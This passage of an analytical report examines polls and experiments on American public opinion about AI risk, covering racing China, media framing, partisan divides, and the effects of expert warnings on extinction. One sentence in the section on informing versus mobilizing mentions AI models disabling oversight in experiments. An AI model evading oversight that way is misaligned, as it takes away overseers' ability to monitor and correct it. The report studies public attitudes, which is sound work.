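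The 73% to 23% result also doesn't show what people would give up for safe development. The question didn't include a downside to it, so anyone who believes that careful companies will also build the best systems could choose it without expecting to lose the lead.

Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April 2026 poll in which the firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter rules for AI, even if these might let China take the lead. A majority wanted the rules. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. In another of the firm's polls a year earlier, a majority of voters had supported maintaining America's lead and slowing China's AI development. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and the lead, and that most choose safety if they can't have both.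 That conclusion fits the three September polls better than the idea that Americans don't care about China.

Voters gave a similar answer in December 2025, when 8 in 10 chose careful development to manage risks and 2 in 10 chose rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (*Fox News' Voters say go slow on AI development*). The result might have been closer if the question had offered "fall behind China" as the alternative to "rapid progress", because "careful" is an attractive word.

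Democrats and Republicans agree more about the speed of AI development than about competition with other countries. In a poll from late May and early June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, but Republicans were more likely to want competing with countries like China to be a high priority.

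### How much American leadership matters to people

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72% of 2,000 Americans considered it important for their country to lead the world in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), the figure was 43%.

Much of this difference comes from the cutoff each organisation chose. RAND's respondents used a scale from 0 to 10, and the 72% includes everyone who chose 6 or more, just above the middle. Counting only scores of 8 or more would have given about 57%. Pew's 43% includes people who called leadership extremely (22%) or very (21%) important, but not the 34% who called it somewhat important (Pew Research Center, 2026). Adding them gives 77%, slightly more than RAND's figure.

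The surveys may still have found a real difference at the top of the scale, where 37% of RAND's respondents chose 10 but only 22% of Pew's said leadership was extremely important. However, the ends of the two scales don't match, and RAND asked about leading in the use of AI as well as its development. Most Americans seem to want their country to lead, but fewer than half feel strongly about it.

People who feel strongly about American leadership in AI tend to be older, male or Republican. In Pew's survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over called it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. The gap between Republicans (54%) and Democrats (34%) was smaller.

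RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that this worry comes from general views of China rather than from fears about AI. If so, a trade dispute could change the answers to questions that mention China, even if nothing happened in AI.

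Few Americans believe the United States leads China in AI, though the usual argument against slowing down depends on that lead. In a Pew survey, 12% said the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, 36% said China was ahead, 18% called the two about equal, and 33% weren't sure. People who think China is ahead might object less to a slowdown, because there is no lead to lose, or more, because the United States would fall further behind. Pew also asked the same people how much they care about the United States leading, so comparing their answers could show whether those who think China is ahead care more.

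### Arguments about falling behind

Company leaders have used China as a reason not to slow down. In 2023, Brad Smith of Microsoft argued that a slowdown would let China race ahead, and Sam Altman of OpenAI told people in democracies that they should want his company to succeed rather than "authoritarian governments". By September 2026, Altman and other leaders were calling for a slower pace.

In September 2023, the AI Policy Institute had YouGov present 1,118 Americans with five versions of the argument that America should have superintelligence before China does. Vox reported that most respondents rejected the argument every time. In one version, 67% agreed that the United States should restrict how powerful AI models can become, even at the risk of American companies falling behind China, and 14% disagreed.

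The result held in all five versions, so it probably doesn't depend on one choice of words, but the institute, which wants stricter oversight, chose all five. Voters also chose stricter rules over the lead in later polls by Change Research, which are useful support because they came from a different pollster.

People who reject the argument may understand the race but see different payoffs. In the example with two companies, a company does better by hurrying because the extra 30 points from the market outweigh an added expected loss of 15. A citizen might gain only 5 points from their country's lead but lose 100 in a disaster. That citizen would be better off if their country took care, whatever the other country did. The calculation changes for someone who expects China to use a lead in AI to threaten the United States, because a US lead is then worth far more to them.

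Raising the threat of China changes some people's answers about AI policy. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked Americans about the pace of AI policy, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then asked again. The share who wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%, "a 14% increase" but still a minority. If that means percentage points, the share was 19% at first. The poll seems to have had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about the threat, so some of the change may have come from people guessing the purpose of the second question.

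GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an earlier experiment with comparison groups. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told all their respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some respondents, chosen at random, also read one of three short news articles:

- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
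- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of everyone.

Respondents then judged two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

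On average, people weakly agreed with both policies. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so support for one policy barely predicted support for the other. Many people apparently saw no conflict between them. A country can pursue both to some extent, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they built weapons while negotiating limits on them. The statements mentioned each policy's possible downsides, but people who accepted those downsides may not have considered how much harder cooperation would be during a military build-up.

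Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. GovAI reports that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, although a percentage is hard to interpret on a scale of agreement. The article quoting Hawking contained the same warning about war but had no clear effect. The three articles and two policies gave six comparisons, and six independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 26% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁶). The Musk result therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

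The experiment also can't show what happens when people first hear the words "arms race", because every participant read them, including those who saw no article. It was about weapons, surveillance and propaganda, and people might react differently to a race towards superintelligence, where the winner could lose control of what it had built.

### International agreements

An agreement between countries could change every country's incentives, as a law can for companies. Gallup found that most Americans favour cooperation between countries in developing AI. But America's New Majority Project found that 74% of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI development, including majorities of Republicans (82%) and Democrats (66%).

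Some people may distrust China to keep an agreement because they think its government is dishonest. Others may see that any government would be tempted to break an agreement that nobody could check, because it would gain by speeding up AI development in secret. To tell these groups apart, pollsters could ask whether people trust the United States to comply. Those who see the temptation should doubt both countries. Pollsters could also ask whether inspections would change people's minds.

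Zhang and Dafoe's respondents thought the United States and China were somewhat less likely than not to be able to cooperate on AI. On average, they put the chance at 48% for making AI systems share human values, the highest of five topics, and 40% for preventing surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties, the lowest. Both figures are from 2018, when few people had used a chatbot and controlling superintelligence was a much more remote question.

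Evidence from China is scarce and comes from an unusual group. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the country's two leading universities. Of these, 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society. The students may know more about AI than most Chinese people and have better prospects of benefiting from it. Their optimism also doesn't show whether they would support limits on AI, since a person can expect great benefits and still want both countries to test their systems.

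The Seismic survey gives some idea of how Europeans see AI developers, but not of whether they would support a treaty. Their answers to questions about racing from US polls would be hard to compare with Americans' answers, because a French or Polish voter who supports a slowdown isn't giving up a national lead. That voter might see an agreement between the United States and China as protection from a race that other countries can't stop.

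Agreements and laws also need a government to enforce them, and Americans have little faith in theirs. Only 31% trusted it to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country covered by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The average was 54%, and in Singapore it was 81%. In the CBS News poll of May 2026, 67% of Americans thought government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that people use AI appropriately. Someone with these doubts could understand that only a rule for everyone would end the race and still not expect such a rule to work.

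Americans don't agree on who should regulate AI. In a Fox News poll, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Only 11% chose the president, who would have to negotiate any agreement with China.

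## How news coverage and events move opinion

Most people learn about AI incidents and expert warnings from the news or from politicians, who choose which ones to mention and how to describe them. That choice can influence opinion in several ways:

- Agenda-setting affects what people think about. During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. Their answers closely matched how much coverage each issue was getting.
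- Framing affects how people think about an issue, through wording or emphasis. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. A programme that was certain to save 200 of them appealed more than a gamble to 72% of participants. In another group, only 22% chose the same programme when its description said that 400 people would die.
- Cue-taking means following politicians one trusts. Geoffrey Cohen (2003) found that American students would support either a generous or a strict welfare policy, depending on which party he said had endorsed it.

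Agenda-setting should affect how much priority people give AI, and cue-taking should produce a gap between the parties. Framing could change almost any survey answer. Surveys alone rarely prove that any of these effects is occurring. Newspapers in Chapel Hill, for instance, may have covered what voters already cared about.

### How much people hear about extinction

It is hard to say how often the news mentions extinction from AI. If it rarely does, agenda-setting would help explain why so few people bring up the risk unprompted. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) says that alarmist coverage often takes up themes of existential risk, citing a 2023 study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins. That doesn't establish what share of coverage mentions extinction, and British headlines from 2023 are a poor guide to what Americans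 read in 2026.

Any count would also depend on which articles qualify as coverage of human extinction. An article about a data centre's electricity use might quote a researcher on extinction in its last paragraph. Counting every article that mentions extinction would give a much larger share than counting only articles mainly about it.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that about three-quarters of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, both in early spring and in early summer 2026. The Straits Times reported that 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026 said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news. Still, these surveys suggest that lack of coverage was not the main reason for any indifference that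 autumn.

The evidence on films is weaker because it consists of opinions from people who did not measure what films do. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that films make an AI takeover seem less likely. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* blamed popular culture for polarised views of AI. One of them pointed out that vivid scenarios make superintelligence easy to talk about, even if the greatest risk lies elsewhere.

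A study of global warming shows how researchers might measure a film's effect on opinion. Anthony Leiserowitz (2004) found that Americans who had seen *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which global warming brings on a sudden ice age, worried more about global warming than those who hadn't. But people who already worried about the climate may have been more likely to see the film. Researchers could better measure the effect of AI films by choosing at random who watches one, then asking everyone about AI a few weeks later.

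### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this argument, cites a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords also called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Some critics add that the distraction benefits technology companies.

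Hoes and Gilardi tested the hypothesis in three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to search the results for a convenient finding.

Participants read five headlines with short opening texts, all about existential risks, present harms or benefits, depending on their group. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

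The table compares the answers of people who read existential-risk headlines with the control group's. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. The adjusted p-values account for the number of comparisons, which matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses.

| What participants judged | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
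| Whether AI could cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Whether AI could cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely present harms are | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How significant present harms would be | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
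| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about extinction made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The effect was small, at 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or about 7% of its range. The question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge that this wording may mix up likelihood and impact. The question also didn't measure how worried people were.

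If the distraction hypothesis were right, the differences for present harms should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though most of those could be due to chance. The exception is from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction considered present harms less significant. That result narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, and it did not recur in the third experiment. The third experiment's published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 is unlikely among Americans like those who took part. This conclusion is less certain for Britain, because half the participants in the second experiment were British and none in the third were.

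In the third experiment, participants rated present harms as much more likely than existential risks. But they rated the two as about equally significant if they happened, which is odd if they took the existential risks literally. A scale that ends at 10 leaves little room to rate extinction much worse than misinformation.

These experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people dismiss present harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense" of attention to present problems. Participants answered right after a single exposure, so the results don't show what years of such headlines would do. Rankings would be a stricter test than ratings, and Hoes and Gilardi collected some in the first two experiments,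 but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

Much of the original complaint was about editors and legislators, whose attention is more limited than the public's. A front page has room for only a few stories, and a committee can hold only so many hearings. Whether warnings about extinction crowd out present harms in newspapers and legislatures depends partly on how much total attention AI receives. Suppose a newspaper runs 20 stories about AI in a month, 10 of them about biased decisions. After a series of warnings it runs 60, of which 30 are about extinction and 15 about bias. The share about bias has fallen from 50% to 25%, but the number has risen by half. Researchers could settle the question by counting articles and hearings on each subject before and after a major warning, but not by showing headlines to members of the public.

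### Describing AI as if it were human

Journalists often write that an AI system "thinks" or "decides", and critics say this gives readers a false idea of what it can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language changes people's views. They analysed answers from 815 US residents who took part between January and May 2026.

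The researchers took one set of excerpts from published articles about the language models behind chatbots and another from articles about recommendation systems, such as the one Netflix uses to suggest films. They edited each set into two versions of seven or eight pages. One version of the language-model text stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other stated that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Ninety-seven of the participants read a fifth text, made up of unedited excerpts about catastrophic dangers.

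Everyone answered questions before and after reading. The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety tests work, and whether AI is good or bad for society. The researchers estimated the effect of human-like language as:

effect = (after − before, human-like version) − (after − before, plain version)

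They then used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect for 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive for the other.

The excerpts about catastrophe did make readers more negative about AI's effect on society (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confident in safety testing. People's views can change in one sitting, so fixed views don't explain why human-like language had no effect. Hou and colleagues suggest that what a text describes may matter more than its style, although they add that small effects could build up over years of reading.

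The evidence was inconclusive on whether human-like descriptions of language models, or even the excerpts about catastrophe, changed participants' views about loss of control. Only 97 people read those excerpts, and participants answered different questions about loss of control before and after reading, so the study could easily have missed a modest change. An alarming article may also make people view AI in general more negatively without persuading them that humans will lose control of it.

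In the Corion experiments, by contrast, participants saw AI as somewhat more harmful when the description said an assistant could choose its own goals. Those descriptions changed what the system could do, while Hou and colleagues changed only the words used to describe it. Together, the studies suggest that a reporter who writes that an AI system "decides" alarms readers less than one who describes the system acting on its own.

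### Whether the events of 2026 changed opinion

To find out whether the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and the insiders' warnings that September changed opinion, we need polls that asked the same question before and after. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that such polls are rare because most surveys measure opinion at only one point in time.

The longest series on extinction comes from YouGov, which asks how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). The figure was 43% that November. YouGov (2025) reported 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June, and YouGov (2026) found 45% around the start of April 2026. The 8-point rise since March 2025 is more than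 chance would explain, but it only brought concern back to about its April 2023 level.

A commenter on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* argues that the question's wording probably biases the results. A constant bias would affect every figure about equally, so changes between them would still be informative.

The table compares this series with other repeated questions. Where an earlier poll's margin isn't known, the calculation assumes it matched the later one.

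| Poll and answer | Earlier | Later | Change in points | Margin for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: AI's effects on society will be negative | 34%, December 2024 | 47%, June 2025 | +13 | about 6 |
| YouGov: the same | 47%, June 2025 | 46%, April 2026 | −1 | about 6 |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46%, April 2023 | 45%, April 2026 | −1 | about 4 |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | +11 | about 5 |
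| Annenberg: AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42%, February–March 2026 | 39%, June–July 2026 | −2 | about 5 |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | +3 | about 4 |

Americans did become more negative about AI, but both clear rises in the table ended before the summer of 2026. Expectations about work had also worsened by then. Birnbaum reported that by March 2026, 70% thought AI was likely to reduce job opportunities, up 14 points from a year earlier. These changes came before the break-in at Hugging Face and the September warnings, so neither could have caused them.

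Annenberg's two surveys are especially useful because 1,241 people took part in both, so changes in their answers can't come from having drawn a different sample. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose by 12 points in four months, with a confidence interval from 7 to 17, so the method can detect a real shift. Views of AI's impact on the country barely moved. The interviews ended on 19 July, too early to capture the reaction to the September warnings.

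Only the Reuters/Ipsos polls were taken both before and after those warnings. The 3-point rise between them is within the margin of error, and the true change could have been anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Reuters noted that 39% was the highest figure since the question was first asked in March, but any series of polls has a highest figure. If the entire 3-point rise came from the 69% who had followed the calls for a slowdown, the figure among them would have risen by about 4 points (3 ÷ 0.69).

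The question is also about AI's current effect on society, so it is not well suited to detecting the effect of a warning about extinction. Someone who read in September that AI might kill everyone within a decade could be newly frightened and still give the same answer as in August.

News and events might change how highly voters rank AI among issues more than how concerned they are about it. In a conversation published by The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make voters treat AI as a leading issue. The magazine asked voters about their top two issues just before the summer, and repeating the question would show whether the break-in and the warnings led more of them to choose AI.

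### Why liberals and conservatives moved apart

Large changes in opinion can cancel out and leave the national figure stable. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%.

The liberals' 19-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. YouGov's April 2026 survey had a margin of error of 3.8 points, about 1.3 times what the simple formula gives, because of weighting. With the same adjustment, the margin is about 7 points for a group of 300 people and about 10 points for the change between two such groups. The conservatives' 1-point drop is well within that margin.

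Every year, Pew Research Center asks the broader question of whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Its figures, from *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), count people who lean towards a party as its supporters.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 45% | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
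| Democrats | 31% | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Concern rose by about 15 points in both parties between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT brought AI to a mass audience. One would expect this when an event reaches everyone and no party has taken a clear position on it. Over the next three years, concern rose by 10 points among Democrats and fell by 10 among Republicans, so the national figure hardly changed.

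The events of summer 2026 can't explain that split, because Pew conducted its latest survey in June. But they may have widened the gap on extinction. If liberals make up about a quarter of the public, a 19-point rise among them would raise the national figure by about 5 points, unless other people became less concerned. YouGov's national figure in April 2026 was no higher than three years earlier, which is weak evidence that some of the rise among liberals came after April.

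Much of the pattern is consistent with people taking cues from party leaders. President Trump backs fast development and has dismissed warnings about AI, while Senator Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. Pew found that the change came mostly from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63% between 2023 and 2026, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Views among moderates in both parties did not change significantly. People with strong political views tend to follow politics more closely, so they are more likely to know what their leaders think.

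The timing fits this explanation less well. Republican concern had started to fall by 2024, before Trump returned to office, although that 4-point drop could be partly chance. In October 2025, the parties were almost equally concerned in Pew's series, and Clearer Thinking found no significant link between politics and overall concern, so the present gap would be very recent.

Some of the gap between left and right may not depend on cues from politicians. Perez and Dutta (2025) found that people's views of AI also vary with their political orientation in Britain, where Trump doesn't lead either main party. Attitudes to business and regulation could divide left and right in both countries. The messenger matters too, since warnings from AI company leaders convinced liberals more than conservatives in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). The same news could therefore widen the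 gap even if no politician commented on it.

The size of the partisan gap also depends on the question. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) and Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, from opposite political sides, both described the parties as close in the Politico poll of September 2026. Among people who had voted for either party in 2024, 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who saw a significant risk, the shares were 43% on the left and 34% on the right. Support for a pause in development was 58% on the left and 44% on the right. That same month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). People may be more likely to answer as members of a party when asked about AI's risks in general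 than when asked about the end of humanity.

Republicans have not followed the president on every AI issue. In Annenberg's surveys, their opposition to new data centres in their own areas rose from 39% to 54% between early spring and early summer 2026. Opposition among Democrats rose by about as much, from 57% to 69%. Both changes are larger than chance would explain. Some Republican candidates had distanced themselves from the administration's approach, and their voters may have followed them. Voters in both parties may also have been reacting to how a nearby data centre would affect them.

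## What expert warnings and campaign messages do

Scientists, company leaders and campaigners try to change public opinion about AI risk, and several groups have tested whether they succeed. Two of the results seem to conflict because the studies measured different things. One measured what people believed, and found that after a lecture on extinction from AI in March 2026, many newcomers to the subject thought extinction more likely than before. The other, in October 2025, measured which campaign messages people thought would make them act, and extinction came last of six themes.

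### Informing, persuading and mobilizing

Informing people means giving them true beliefs they didn't have before. Testing whether a message does this requires questions with right answers, like those the Future of Life Institute asked Americans about what AI can already do. Asking them before and after a lecture would show whether the audience learned anything.

Persuading people means changing what they believe or want, whether or not the new view is correct. The best way to test whether a message persuades is to choose at random who receives it and then ask everyone the same questions. Otherwise, researchers can't separate the message's effect from that of other events in the meantime.

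Mobilizing people means getting them to do something, such as sign a petition or vote for a different candidate. Researchers have to count actions, because many people who say they will write to a politician never do.

A message can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others. Someone might learn that AI models have disabled oversight in experiments, conclude that developers have the problem under control, and do nothing. An invented story about a murderous robot could persuade thousands of people without informing any of them. Most voters in Jain's poll who said AI would probably cause human extinction didn't rank it among their top two issues, so they were persuaded but apparently not mobilized.

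### A lecture at Harvard

The lecture took place on 11 March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote the book it was based on, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, including with counterarguments Kestin had collected from colleagues and others. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Attendees answered an anonymous survey before and after.

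The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similar loss of human power, assuming that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the median answer rose over one evening from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. They report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoint of each range. But 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved further because the middle answer crossed into the next range, whose midpoint is 20 points higher.

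| Familiarity with the subject before the event | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of those 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them, but these numbers are far too small to show that experts found the arguments weak. The survey also asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds may have understated how much they knew beforehand, and those who hadn't may have overstated it. Either would exaggerate the pattern in the table.

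Chance can't plausibly explain the overall rise. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down, at least 29 of 35 would go up only about once in 17,000 tries. But without a comparison group, the study can't show what caused the rise. People may have found the arguments convincing, felt they ought to agree with the speaker, or thought harder about the question the second time. Randomly assigning some people to hear a sceptic's lecture would help separate these explanations.

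Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates changed tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs rather than just become confused. They may be right, but a persuasive speaker with a bad argument could also change people's estimates and make them more confident.

The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the lecture was 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, and 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People who begin as sceptics might react differently. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because they weren't impressed, the matched answers overstate the effect.

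The 70% figure is also easy to misquote, because it applies only if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to intervene could give a much lower overall estimate.

The speaker and the moderator ran the study, and Soares in particular would like such events to work. They published the exact questions and discuss most of these weaknesses, which makes the study easier to trust, but someone with no stake in the answer should still repeat it.

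### Articles and videos

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed each of 350 Americans one of seven articles or videos from news organisations, with 50 people per item. Before and after seeing it, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century, estimated the probability that AI would do so, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

The results in the table are approximate. The first column of figures is the share of people who listed AI for the first time or moved it up their list.

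| Item | Listed AI or moved it up | Mean probability, change in points | Mean concern, change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | +8 | +1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | +9 | +1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | +9 | +1.3 |
| *Time*, by Yudkowsky | 48% | +11 | +1.3 |
| *Time*, by Barten and Yampolskiy | – | +4 | +1.3 |
| Fox News article | 30% | +4 | +0.9 |
| Fox News video | 30% | +8 | +0.7 |

Every item made people more concerned on average, but the first column is weak evidence of persuasion. Someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will think of AI when asked about extinction a minute later, and will guess what answer the researchers want. The study also had no comparison group and measured only immediate effects.

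The Observatory suggests that outlets people trust have more influence. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox News. But trust in the outlet doesn't explain why one *Time* article raised the probability estimate by 11 points and the other by 4. Unless that gap is due to chance, what an article argues must matter too. With 50 people per item, even the difference between 52% and 30% in the first column has a margin of error of about 19 points. A better test of the effect of trust would show people the same article under different outlets' logos.

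Noah Wilson ran a pilot test of a three-minute text explaining superintelligence. It was based on an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child who has inherited a company must hire an adult to run it. Afterwards, 52% of readers said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Asking people whether a text has changed their minds encourages them to say yes, so comparing their answers with those of people who hadn't read it would be more convincing.

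In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, more Americans also now name AI as a cause of extinction without being prompted. The share who did so before seeing any material rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. The study's own videos can't have influenced these answers. Public warnings may have contributed to the increase, but ChatGPT and other AI tools spread during the same years, and the trend doesn't show which mattered more.

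### Ranking messages against each other

None of these studies tested whether people would act. Trippenbach and colleagues came closer by asking 1,063 Americans, on 20 and 21 October 2025, which messages would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

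Each person answered 15 questions. Each question displayed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling one. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message top marks, as they can on a rating scale. A simple way to turn the choices into a score is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

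In this survey, each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18). A message that people picked as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 500 times would score 0.2.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also scored well. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score. They ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

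A message with a low score may still persuade people. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average about zero however good or bad the messages are. Suppose everyone has a 60% chance of signing a petition after reading the best message and a 55% chance after reading the worst, with the other 16 in between. People who choose accurately will always pick the best message when they see it and always reject the worst, so those two messages will score +1 and −1. The scores would be the same if the worst message persuaded nobody.

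In an AI Policy Institute survey from June 2026, likely voters judged a message on its own. 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed, and 7% disagreed. This result looks different from the message test's but doesn't contradict it, because people can agree with a statement and still find another one more compelling. Agreeing is also easy, so the 84% is weak evidence of how many would act on their concern.

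Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can greatly lower a theme's average. This happened with mental health, where respondents disliked a message that began "AI was a good therapist". Without it, the theme's average was about zero. Other messages about extinction might also do better, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme generally mattered more than how a message presented it.

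Even the winning theme, jobs, may not mobilize people. In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job worries with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

A field test would be more informative than another survey. A campaign could send different messages to randomly chosen parts of its mailing list and compare how many people sign. With 10,000 people per message, it could detect a difference as small as 2% versus 1.6% signing. People on the list are not typical, but they are the people the campaign most needs to mobilize.

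### Whether warnings about extinction have failed

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that three years of prominent warnings about extinction have not produced a mass movement. They blame the biases discussed earlier, such as the tendency to avoid thinking about death, but admit that nobody has directly tested these explanations for AI.

Americans seemed to take extinction seriously in September 2026, when 63% of respondents to a Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The poll was conducted just after several insiders had issued warnings. It suggests that people can take such warnings in, since those who dismissed the subject out of fear would be unlikely to answer that way. But it doesn't show that anyone acted, or that the warnings caused the concern. YouGov's longest series found about as much concern in 2023 as in April 2026.

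Warnings may also change policy without a mass movement. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that elites and institutions mostly decide what happens on issues the public gives low priority. Blaze Media reported that warnings from current and former Anthropic employees prompted Amodei to publish his essay calling for a slowdown. This is only one outlet's account of his motives, but if it is right, talk of extinction influenced one of the most important AI companies before it influenced many voters.

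### Stated odds and expert agreement

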